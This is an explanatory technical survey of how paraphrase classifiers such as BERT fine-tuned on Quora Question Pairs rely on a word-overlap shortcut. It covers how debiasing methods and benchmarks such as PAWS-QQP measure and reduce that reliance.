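# Measuring whether debiasing changes what paraphrase classifiers rely on

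## Paraphrase classifiers, the word-overlap shortcut, and what reliance means

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Question-and-answer sites use it to find duplicate questions, and translation and search systems use it to match texts that express the same meaning in different words. A paraphrase classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label sentence pairs as paraphrases or non-paraphrases. A typical classifier labels nine in ten pairs correctly on its usual test, but only about one in three on a test full of non-paraphrases that reuse the same words in a different order.

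The usual explanation is that the classifier relies on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in general. Here the shortcut is the number of words the two sentences share. Debiasing means training or editing a model so that its predictions depend less on a shortcut. Judging whether debiasing has worked requires a definition of "depend", a word the literature uses loosely.

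### From a sentence pair to a label

Most of these classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, or from a successor such as RoBERTa or ELECTRA. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each vector reflects the text on both sides of its token. BERT learns to do this in pretraining, largely by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning then trains it further on labelled examples of one task.

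For sentence pairs the procedure in *BERT* (2018) is short. Both sentences enter as one sequence. A special classification token, CLS, stands at the front, and a separator token marks the boundary between the sentences. Every token also carries a learned code for its position and another for the sentence it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT the sequence then passes through twelve layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from all the others, across both sentences. The final vector at the CLS position, a list of 768 numbers called C, stands for the pair as a whole. A classification layer multiplies C by a weight matrix W, which has one row per label, and a softmax function turns the two results into probabilities that sum to one:

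p(label | pair) = softmax(C Wᵀ)

With two labels, W holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, which are the only new parameters. Training adjusts both these and the 110 million pretrained parameters to raise the probability of the correct label.

BERT receives word positions as part of its input, so this design doesn't force it to treat a sentence as a bag of words, which is a word count that ignores order. If a fine-tuned BERT treats sentences this way, it learned that behavior. The predicted label depends only on what reaches the CLS vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that this vector discards, so a feature can be present in the network without influencing the decision.

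### Quora's questions and the overlap shortcut

The standard training data is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of user questions that Quora released in 2017, each labeled as duplicate or not. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a collection of language-understanding tests, report 364,000 training pairs and a 63% share of non-paraphrases. The labels are noisy. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) found no detailed account of how Quora produced them and cited the company's disclaimer about their quality.

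Several measures of shared wording are in use. The most convenient for sentence pairs is the lexical overlap of Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*: the number of unique words two texts share, divided by the number of unique words in the shorter one. Take two questions:

- Can a bad person become good?
- Can a good person become bad?

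Each question has six unique words (can, a, bad, person, become, good), and all six occur in both. The overlap is therefore 6/6 = 1, the highest possible value, even though the questions have opposite meanings. "Can a person become good?" also has an overlap of 1 with the first question, because all five of its words occur there and the missing "bad" does not lower the score.

The pair comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which reports that a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP labels it a paraphrase. *PAWS* also gives an example where word overlap ranks two candidates in the wrong order. "Flights from New York to Florida" shares four of five words with its paraphrase "Flights to Florida from NYC", an overlap of 0.8. Its overlap with "Flights from Florida to New York" is 1, although that is a different journey.

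Counting shared words still works well on QQP. People who ask the same question tend to use the same words, and Quora's non-duplicates are mostly related questions that differ in wording as well as in meaning. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of unique words across both sentences. It averaged 0.51 for QQP's paraphrases and 0.34 for its non-paraphrases. The cue is even stronger when the overlap is complete. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 QQP pairs with identical bags of words, and only 20% of them were non-paraphrases. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 247 such non-paraphrases in the training data, fewer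 than one pair in a thousand, so a classifier can get all of them wrong with almost no increase in its training loss.

That scarcity results from how Quora's negatives came about, and dataset builders can avoid it. For example, the Turkish counterpart of QQP in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) deliberately draws some of its non-duplicates from question pairs with very similar wording.

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to supply the missing pairs. Their main method is word swapping. A program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or with a type such as "location" if it is a name, and keeps the sequence of tags as a template. It then refills the template with the sentence's own words in a new arrangement, and a language model picks the most natural result. Human annotators correct or reject the output, five raters judge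 whether each pair is a paraphrase, and a pair stays in only if at least four agree. Swapping tends to change the meaning, so they added a second method, back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into German and back. This mostly yields true paraphrases with some reordering.

PAWS applies back-translation only to sentences from Wikipedia, because the translation models did poorly on Quora questions. PAWS-QQP, the part that matters most for classifiers trained on QQP, was therefore made by word swapping alone. It has 12,665 pairs, split into 11,988 for training and 677 for development, and 31.3% of all pairs are paraphrases. It has no test set, and researchers generally report accuracy on the 677 development pairs.

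PAWS-QQP is a challenge set, a test set built so that the word-overlap shortcut often or always gives the wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP's own test set and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) reports that a simple bag-of-words model reached 28.21% accuracy and an F1 score of 44.01 on PAWS-QQP. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would get the same scores if 28.2% of the pairs were paraphrases. A classifier that relied only on word overlap would therefore score about 28% on this set, and BERT scored only about five points higher.

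### Single words as shortcuts

Overlap is a property of the pair, but a single word can also be a shortcut if it appears more often with one label than with the other. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for six words, among them "not", "never" and "any", in the second question of each QQP pair. At least one appeared in 6.2% of non-paraphrases and 4.0% of paraphrases. Seeing one of these words modestly raises the chance that a pair is a non-paraphrase, from 63% across QQP to about 73%, and few pairs are affected.

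It is much larger in natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the MNLI dataset, the same words appear in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested whether models learn such associations between words and labels. They gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on the inference dataset SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the data against the 50 most weakly associated. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the strongly associated words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model on RTE, a far smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment. Gardner and colleagues concede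 that single-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the words in a full sentence.

### Erring, encoding and depending

A researcher who writes that a classifier "relies on overlap" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

One claim is that the classifier errs where the shortcut errs. Testing it takes only conflicting pairs, whose true label disagrees with the shortcut's prediction, as in the good-and-bad-person example. (In a consistent pair, the label and the prediction agree, as with "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", which QQP counts as a paraphrase.) BERT's 33.5% on PAWS-QQP supports this claim but not, by itself, a stronger one, because the errors can have other causes. For example, Tu and colleagues found that PAWS sentences are long, averaging 20.7 words, and that BERT and RoBERTa do worse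 on them as length and syntactic complexity increase.

A model can do badly on a challenge set for reasons other than reliance on word overlap, and the clearest example comes from natural language inference. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested one RoBERTa-large model on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, so the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer on both. The model got 56.2% right on pairs from HANS, a challenge set generated from templates, and 93.6% right on pairs from the development data of MNLI, the dataset it was trained on. However, HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that open with "Probably".

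A different claim is that the classifier encodes overlap, meaning that its internal vectors contain information about overlap that a probe (a small classifier trained on those vectors) can recover. This is little evidence that the classifier uses overlap to decide, because a network that compares two sentences properly has to represent which words match, if only to work out what the remaining words change. In Joshi and colleagues' inference experiments, a probe recovered overlap about as easily after debiasing as before.

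The claim that matters for debiasing is that the prediction depends on overlap, and "reliance" from here on means this. It is a claim about what would happen under a change. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the standard notation of causal inference, in which do(X := x) means that someone sets the feature X to the value x while leaving the rest of the process alone. Eisenstein applies it to the true label. Applied to the classifier's output instead, it gives a definition of reliance:

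R(m) = E[ p(paraphrase | do(overlap := high), m) − p(paraphrase | do(overlap := low), m) ]

p is the classifier's predicted probability, m is the true meaning relation (paraphrase or non-paraphrase), and E is the average over sentence pairs with that relation. In practice, one rewrites a pair to lower its overlap without changing the relation, then subtracts the new probability from the old. In the running example, the second question could become "Could a virtuous individual turn wicked?". The two questions would then share only "a", so the overlap would drop from 1 to 1/6, and the pair would still be a non-paraphrase. If a classifier gave the original pair a probability of 0.9 and the rewritten pair 0.3 (invented figures), this pair would contribute a difference of 0.6 to the average.

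No one can change the word overlap of an English sentence pair while "leaving the rest alone". The rewritten question also has rarer words and a stiffer tone, and the classifier may respond to those. Every estimate of R is therefore an approximation.

In practice, the three claims do not always hold together. Bandel and colleagues define use of the shortcut as basing a prediction on the identity of words rather than their meaning, but they measure it by comparing accuracy on consistent and conflicting pairs, which is evidence of erring. BERT also makes mistakes that a classifier that only counted shared words could not make. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* paired QQP questions with exact copies of themselves, and a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP labelled 2.4% of these pairs non-paraphrases, even though all of them had maximum overlap. Any reliance BERT has on overlap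 is therefore partial, which is a reason to measure how much it relies on overlap, not just whether it does.

### How much reliance is right

The right amount of reliance on overlap is above zero for any fallible classifier, and it depends on the population of pairs the classifier will be used on. A classifier that always identified the meaning relation correctly and with certainty would have R = 0, because the relation stays fixed while the overlap changes. Real classifiers are often uncertain, and under uncertainty overlap is evidence. About 80% of QQP pairs with identical bags of words are paraphrases, against 37% of QQP pairs overall. If a classifier can't tell from word order whether such a pair is a paraphrase, a probability near 0.8 is therefore the sensible output. The same output would be far too high on PAWS-QQP, where only 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases.

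Gardner and colleagues take the stricter view that *all* simple correlations between a feature and a label are spurious in a language-understanding task. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label, so with two labels, p(y | xᵢ) must equal 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. In their example, the word "amazing" in film reviews correlates with praise, but a competent reader does not judge by the word alone because it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. The information is in how words combine, so a test does not measure understanding if a model can score well without combining them.

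Joshi and colleagues respond that this uses one name for two different things, which they distinguish with two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature of an example would change its label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. Word overlap in natural language inference scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence, or "paid" with "liked", removes the entailment; only a near-synonym, such as "an actor" for "the actor", preserves it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that even an ideal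 model must use such a feature, and that the problem is using it while ignoring the other features.

The argument also applies to paraphrase. If "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" is changed to "Shanghai vs Tokyo?", it is no longer a paraphrase of "Bangkok vs Shanghai?", so overlap is close to necessary. The good-and-bad-person pair shows that it is not sufficient. But this test of necessity swaps in words that may change the meaning, whereas R holds the meaning fixed. An ideal reader has to notice which words match, so it "relies on overlap" as Joshi and colleagues use the phrase, but it would still have R = 0. Their argument is a good reason not to strip overlap out of a model's internal vectors, but it does not justify tolerating a large R.

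Joshi and colleagues' experiment on balanced data is harder to interpret. They trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with the labels balanced so that overlap did not predict them, and then tested it on low-overlap pairs. It did poorly, especially on entailment. The same procedure produced no large difference with an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added. So a model's performance can still depend on overlap even when its training data meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. The likely cause, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, is that low-overlap entailments require world knowledge that high-overlap ones do not. If so, the result is due as much to missing training examples as to the nature of the feature.

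The two positions are closer than they look, because Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. They object only to treating it as a sign of understanding. Their analysis also uses single words as the simple features, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so applying their rule to it goes beyond their analysis. The extended rule makes sense for building tests, since counting shared words gives a model no advantage on a set in which half of the full-overlap pairs are paraphrases. It is more doubtful for training data, because *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing too little leaves spurious correlations in place and balancing too much discards meaningful signal.

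Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show why statistics alone cannot settle the dispute. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" correlates with praise, although changing it would not change the review's verdict. If negated and plain sentences are equally common in positive and negative reviews, "isn't" correlates with neither, although removing it reverses the verdict. Deciding which changes should matter therefore requires knowledge of the task. For paraphrase, a rewording that preserves the meaning relation between the two sentences should not change the label. That rule is simple to state, but a person, or a very good rewriting system, has to confirm that each edited pair preserves the relation.

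## How debiasing methods work and what they gain on PAWS

Fine-tuning adjusts a classifier to reduce a loss. For one sentence pair, the loss is −log p_m, where p_m is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Every pair counts equally, so the many QQP pairs whose labels word overlap predicts correctly outweigh the few it predicts incorrectly. Most debiasing methods change this balance but keep the data and the architecture. This requires an estimate of how well the shortcut alone predicts each pair's label.

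### The bias-only model

The estimate comes from a bias-only model, a weak or restricted classifier that captures the shortcut. Let p_b be the probability this model gives to the correct label. A high p_b indicates that the pair is consistent with the shortcut, and a low p_b indicates that it conflicts.

The most direct way to build such a model is to give a small classifier only overlap features. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) used hand-made features such as the percentage of one sentence's words that also occur in the other and the average distance between the two sentences' word vectors. Its classifier labelled almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly, and p_b was above 0.8 on 53% of all pairs, compared with only 12% on MNLI, the inference dataset.

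Hand-made features require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, describe two alternatives. One is to train a much smaller network, TinyBERT, relying on its limited size to keep it to simple features. The other is to train a full-size BERT briefly on a small sample, the method of a second paper by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. For QQP, they trained on 500 pairs for four passes.

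The case for brief training rests on an experiment with an artificial shortcut. The experiment added a number to 30% of MNLI's training examples and made it match the correct label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on a test set where the number was always right and almost 0% on one where it was always wrong. BERT evidently learns an easy cue first, although a number that gives the label is a far easier cue than word overlap. In a test of real shortcuts on MNLI, ten briefly trained models scored 79–85% on the examples that an overlap classifier could solve and 56–59% on the rest, but they showed a similar difference for cues in the hypothesis alone. So a briefly trained model captures a mixture of shortcuts. The evidence for QQP is weaker, because the briefly trained model was chosen to have 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training pairs, and a model that always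 answered "non-paraphrase" would score about 63%.

### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

Example reweighting multiplies each pair's loss by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong label:

L = −(1 − p_b) log p_m

Take a consistent pair with p_b = 0.9 and p_m = 0.6, and a conflicting pair with p_b = 0.1 and p_m = 0.4. Ordinary training gives them losses of 0.51 and 0.92. Reweighting reduces these to 0.05 and 0.82, so the conflicting pair now dominates. (Less-Learn-Shortcut, a related method, derives the weights from individual words that correlate with a label.)

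Debiased focal loss adds an exponent γ that controls how sharply the weights fall:

L = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and at γ = 1 it is reweighting. At γ = 2 the two pairs have weights of 0.01 and 0.81, a ratio of 81, compared with 9 at γ = 1. The original focal loss computed the weight from the classifier's own confidence, while the debiased version uses the confidence of the bias-only model.

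Both methods discard training signal, including a lot of it on QQP. With the hand-made overlap model, more than half of the QQP pairs would have a reweighting factor below 0.2.

### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the results to sum to one, and trains on the combined prediction. With two labels, the combined probability of the correct one is

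p_c = p_b p_m / [p_b p_m + (1 − p_b)(1 − p_m)]

and the loss is −log p_c. For the consistent pair, p_c = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93, and the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.07. For the conflicting pair, p_c = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.54), or about 0.07, and the loss rises from 0.92 to 2.67.

In ordinary training, each pair pushes up the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p_m. With this loss, the push is proportional to 1 − p_c instead, so it drops from 0.40 to 0.07 on the consistent pair and rises from 0.60 to 0.93 on the conflicting one. Product of experts can therefore strengthen a pair's influence as well as weaken it, whereas reweighting can only weaken it. In the usual version, training updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time.

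As a limiting case, suppose that neither the main model nor the bias-only model can distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases among QQP pairs with identical bags of words, and that the bias-only model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.8. About 80% of these pairs are paraphrases, so the combined prediction fits the data best at 0.8, which requires the main model to output 0.5. Training therefore pushes the main model towards 0.5 on these pairs. That would reduce R, the measure of reliance defined earlier, without teaching the model anything about word order. It would also lower accuracy on QQP, where 0.8 was the better prediction.

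An inference experiment in *Mind the Trade-off* fits this account. Product of experts improved a BERT-base model on HANS, the overlap challenge set, but lowered its accuracy on MNLI. Multiplying the bias-only model back in at test time returned MNLI accuracy to its old level and brought back the poor performance on HANS. Learned-mixin, a variant of product of experts, lets the main model learn how much of the bias-only prediction to include for each example.

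The loss contains p_b and p_m but no term for the network's internal vectors, so two networks with the same output probabilities have the same loss even if their vectors hold different information about overlap. Similarly, Mendelson and Belinkov point out that better scores on challenge sets do not show what happened to the representation.

### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to keep every pair in play. They first fine-tune a teacher, an ordinary BERT-base classifier, on the full dataset. They then soften the teacher's probability t_j for each label j according to p_b:

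s_j = t_j^(1 − p_b) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − p_b)

Finally, they train a fresh BERT-base model to match the softened probabilities, with the loss −Σ_j s_j log p_m,j, where p_m,j is the new model's probability for label j. Softening leaves the teacher's output almost unchanged when p_b is near 0 and brings it close to an even split when p_b is near 1. For example, if the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the target is 0.93 when p_b = 0.1 and 0.57 when p_b = 0.9.

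Softening never changes which label has the highest probability. The new model still learns the right answer from a consistent pair, only less confidently, which is why the method loses less accuracy on the original test data. But when the teacher mislabels a conflicting pair, p_b is low, and the new model learns the mistake almost unchanged. QQP also has so many consistent pairs that most targets end up close to an even split, and the paper attributes the method's small loss of accuracy on QQP to this.

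### A penalty on the most influential words

Divergence-based regularization acts on the input as well as the loss. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, fine-tune a BERT-base model and use its gradients to find the three tokens that contribute most to each prediction. A small bias-only model then tries to predict the label from those three tokens. The more lopsided its output, the higher the pair's "shortcut degree", a number between 0 and 1. While training the final classifier, they mask the three tokens with a probability equal to that degree and add a penalty for any change in the prediction:

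L = −log p_m + λ · JSD(p_original, p_masked)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ is 1.5 for QQP.

This is the only loss described so far that compares predictions on two versions of the same pair, as the definition of R requires. But masking a word removes its meaning along with any overlap it creates. In "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", the most influential tokens could well be "good" and "bad". The penalty would then teach the classifier to ignore the words whose order determines whether the sentences are paraphrases. Li and colleagues recognize that influential words can be legitimate evidence, so they mask them probabilistically instead of always. This made little difference on PAWS, where accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 41.2% with constant masking.

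### Changing what the classifier trains on

Another group of methods keeps the ordinary loss and changes the mix of training pairs. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues select "forgettable" examples. They train a simple bag-of-words classifier for five epochs (passes over the data) and record its answer to every training pair in each epoch. A pair is forgettable if the classifier gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. On QQP this selects 71,116 of 384,348 pairs. Overlap hardly predicts the label among these pairs, because the average Jaccard index is 0.48 for paraphrases and 0.49 for non-paraphrases, without the gap found in QQP as a whole.

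They then fine-tune BERT-base on all of QQP for three epochs and on the forgettable pairs alone for three more, at a lower learning rate. Accuracy rises from 34.5% to 48.8% on PAWS-QQP and falls from 90.9% to 89.0% on QQP. Larger models also improve on PAWS-QQP, with the pretrained model XLNet-large rising from 48.4% to 65.2%. A control on the inference task suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just the extra training. Randomly chosen MNLI examples raise BERT-base's HANS accuracy by less than one point, while the same number of forgettable examples raise it by more than seven.

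The simplest and most effective remedy is to add PAWS pairs to the training data. When Zhang and colleagues added the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs to QQP, BERT's accuracy on the PAWS-QQP development pairs rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its QQP accuracy stayed at 90.5%. A bag-of-words model trained with the same extra data went only from 29.0% to 30.0%, so the new pairs help a model only if it can represent word order.

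Even this remedy can create a new shortcut, because in PAWS-QQP high overlap goes with *non*-paraphrases, the reverse of QQP. Zhang and colleagues kept some pairs of identical sentences in the training data, about 8% of the corpus, because without them a trained model would rate identical sentences as dissimilar. What a model learns from PAWS-QQP also carries over only partly to other text. They tested DIIN, a smaller network, on the Wikipedia part of PAWS and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking score. DIIN scored 46.0 after training on QQP alone, 70.5 with PAWS-QQP added, and 92.9 with Wikipedia pairs added instead.

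Debiasing can also help when the training data includes PAWS pairs. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested on about 10,000 others. BERT-base reached 71.6% accuracy without debiasing and 77.1% with confidence regularization. Product of experts raised accuracy on non-paraphrases to 93% but greatly lowered it on paraphrases.

In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) doubt that the bias-only approach suits this task. They say it has had limited success with paraphrase models, which they attribute to differences in how each dataset's non-paraphrases were collected. They train one text-generating model on paraphrases and another on non-paraphrases, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the second sentence given the first. When a test pair looks unlike the training data, they reduce the weight of the non-paraphrase model. Across seven combinations of training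 and test data, their method beat standard classifiers by an average of 8.4% in accuracy.

### What the scores are worth

Papers report PAWS results as accuracy or as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "paraphrase" label. Precision is the share of pairs labelled "paraphrase" that are paraphrases, and recall is the share of paraphrases that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that always answers "paraphrase" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of paraphrases in the test set, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π).

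For PAWS-QQP as a whole, the share of paraphrases, π, is 31.3%, which gives a baseline F1 of 47.7. But models are usually tested on the 677 development pairs, and judging from the bag-of-words scores quoted earlier, only 191 of those (28.2%) are paraphrases. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues combined BERT's accuracies in *Mind the Trade-off*, 96.9% on paraphrases and 9.8% on non-paraphrases, into an overall accuracy of 34.3%, which also requires a share of about 28%. The baseline F1 on the development pairs is therefore 44.0.

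Much of the F1 evidence comes from *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces READ, which applies the bias-only idea to the network's attention. It compares READ with kernel whitening, which transforms the sentence vectors, and with masking, which removes some of the network's weights. The table groups results by source paper because each paper has its own baseline. All trained models are BERT-base. Figures in italics are calculated from published accuracies on each label.

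| Training method | Results from | QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | Utama and colleagues | *91.0* | *34.3* | *45.4* |
| Product of experts | same | *88.8* | *55.9* | *47.6* |
| Learned-mixin | same | *86.6* | *56.8* | *47.6* |
| Confidence regularization | same | *89.1* | *39.8* | *46.1* |
| No debiasing | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 90.9 | 34.5 | – |
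| Forgettable examples | same | 89.0 | 48.8 ± 5.2 | – |
| No debiasing | Li and colleagues | 91.0 | 33.5 | – |
| Divergence-based regularization | same | 90.7 | 41.8 | – |
| No debiasing | Wang and colleagues | 88.4 (F1) | – | 44.0 |
| Kernel whitening | same | – | – | *45.2* |
| Masking | same | 89.6 (F1) | – | 44.3 |
| READ | same | 84.5 (F1) | – | 46.7 ± 1.7 |
| No debiasing | Zhang and colleagues | 90.5 | 33.5 | – |
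| PAWS pairs added | same | 90.5 | 85.0 | – |
| Always "paraphrase" | label balance | – | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| Always "non-paraphrase" | label balance | – | 71.8 | 0 |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, undebiased BERT has the same F1 on PAWS as a program that never reads the sentences. Masking improves on that score by 0.3 points, kernel whitening by 1.2, confidence regularization by 2.1 and READ by 2.7. READ's gain is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.7, and its F1 on QQP fell by almost four points. The gain for confidence regularization is overstated because Wang and colleagues computed its F1 of 46.1 from accuracies in *Mind the Trade-off* but took the 44.0 for undebiased BERT from another paper. The same conversion gives 45.4 for the undebiased BERT in *Mind the Trade-off*, which reduces the gain to 0.6.

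F1 is also a poor instrument for this job. It gives no direct credit for correctly rejecting a non-paraphrase, and that is the main thing debiasing should improve. Product of experts raised accuracy on PAWS non-paraphrases from 9.8% to 49.9% while accuracy on paraphrases fell from 96.9% to 71.0%, yet F1 moved by only about two points. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* reports F1 for each label separately and shows the same pattern. With hand-made overlap features, product of experts took the F1 for paraphrases from 48.7 to 50.3 and the F1 for non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 61.2. (Those scores imply a test set with more paraphrases, so they do not belong in the table.)

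Accuracy has the opposite fault. It rises when a model answers "non-paraphrase" more often, even if the model is no better at telling the two labels apart. A program that always gives that answer scores 71.8%, more than any model in the table that did not train on PAWS pairs. The mean of the accuracies on the two labels is a fairer summary because it is 50% for any constant answer. On this measure, plain BERT scores 53%, confidence regularization 55%, product of experts 60% and learned-mixin 61%. These gains are real but much smaller than the rise in accuracy from 34% to 56%.

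Part of the remaining gain could come from a shifted threshold. In the inference task, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that plain BERT could separate entailments from non-entailments on HANS if the threshold for "entailment" was very high. Retraining on forgettable examples moved the best threshold to the usual 0.5. A model can improve on a challenge set by predicting one label less often, with little change in how it compares the sentences.

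The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this problem because it covers every threshold. A random ranking scores about 28 on the PAWS-QQP development pairs, roughly the percentage that are paraphrases. BERT scored 35.1 when trained on QQP alone and 83.1 when PAWS pairs were added to the training data, so it learned to tell the pairs apart. The results for the other methods in the table are accuracies or F1 scores at a single threshold, which cannot show whether a model tells the pairs apart better or just labels fewer of them as paraphrases.

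### Where the benchmark stands

Researchers were still using PAWS-QQP to test debiasing in 2025, on much the same kind of model as in 2019. Li and colleagues tested BERT-base and report 41.8%, well below the 56.8% they list for learned-mixin, though their method loses only 0.3 points on QQP while learned-mixin loses more than four. They leave prompted large language models to future work. A high score from such a model would be hard to interpret as evidence about debiasing, because PAWS has been public since 2019 and its pairs may be in the training text. Training on 12,000 of them was enough to take BERT to 85%. The test is therefore informative mainly for a classifier whose training data is known to lack such pairs.

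PAWS also tests for only one of the two errors that relying on word overlap should cause. It includes non-paraphrases that share many words, which an overlap-reliant classifier should wrongly accept, but no paraphrases that share few words, which it should wrongly reject. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, collected pairs of the missing kind by paying people to rewrite a sentence so that each version implied the other but the wording differed as much as possible. A separate inference model checked the implication, and participants were paid more when the sentences scored lower on a measure of similarity. They produced 5,007 pairs, of which 2,659 met both conditions. Classifiers trained on existing paraphrase data did barely better than chance on the collected pairs. Further training on pairs of this kind raised their Matthews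 correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, by up to 0.307.

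## Accuracy gaps between pairs that fit the shortcut and pairs that break it

A single accuracy figure for PAWS-QQP mixes two kinds of pair. Every pair has high overlap, so the shortcut always predicts "paraphrase", which makes the paraphrases consistent pairs and the non-paraphrases conflicting pairs. A classifier that relies on overlap should do well on the paraphrases and badly on the non-paraphrases, and the size of that gap can be used to measure how much it relies on overlap.

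### The HEUR score

Bandel and colleagues turn the gap into a number, the HEUR score (short for "heuristic"):

HEUR = accuracy on consistent pairs − accuracy on conflicting pairs

They fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA models of several sizes on QQP and tested them on the 677 PAWS-QQP development pairs after one epoch and after six. After one epoch, RoBERTa-base labelled 93.7% of the paraphrases and 9.3% of the non-paraphrases correctly, for a HEUR score of 84.4. After six epochs, it labelled 90.1% and 21.9% correctly, and the score fell to 68.2.

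The table gives all the paper's paraphrase results, each the median of six runs. The last column is calculated as the mean of the two PAWS accuracies. A classifier that gives every pair the same answer would score 50% on this mean.

| Model | Epochs | QQP accuracy | PAWS paraphrases | PAWS non-paraphrases | HEUR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 9.3 | 84.4 | *51.5* |
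| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 21.9 | 68.2 | *56.0* |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 19.0 | 76.0 | *57.0* |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 23.9 | 70.9 | *59.4* |
| ELECTRA-small | 1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 6.2 | 87.0 | *49.7* |
| ELECTRA-small | 6 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 10.6 | 81.0 | *51.1* |
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 17.5 | 71.8 | *53.4* |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 | *62.3* |
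| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 23.9 | 74.5 | *61.2* |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 42.0 | 51.7 | *67.9* |

Longer training lowered the HEUR score for all five models. Larger models usually scored lower too. The only exceptions were RoBERTa-large, which scored 2.7 points higher than RoBERTa-base after six epochs, and ELECTRA-large, which scored 2.7 points higher than ELECTRA-base after one. In both cases the large model was more accurate on both the conflicting and the consistent pairs. Its score was higher only because it gained more on the consistent pairs, and the subtraction counts those correct answers against it. By mean accuracy, every larger model beats the smaller ones in its family after the same number of epochs.

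### Longer training as a baseline

Five extra epochs of ordinary training raised QQP accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points and mean PAWS accuracy by 1.4 to 8.9 points. Debiasing usually raises PAWS accuracy but lowers QQP accuracy somewhat. If ordinary training improves both, a debiased model has to do better than one trained for just as long without debiasing.

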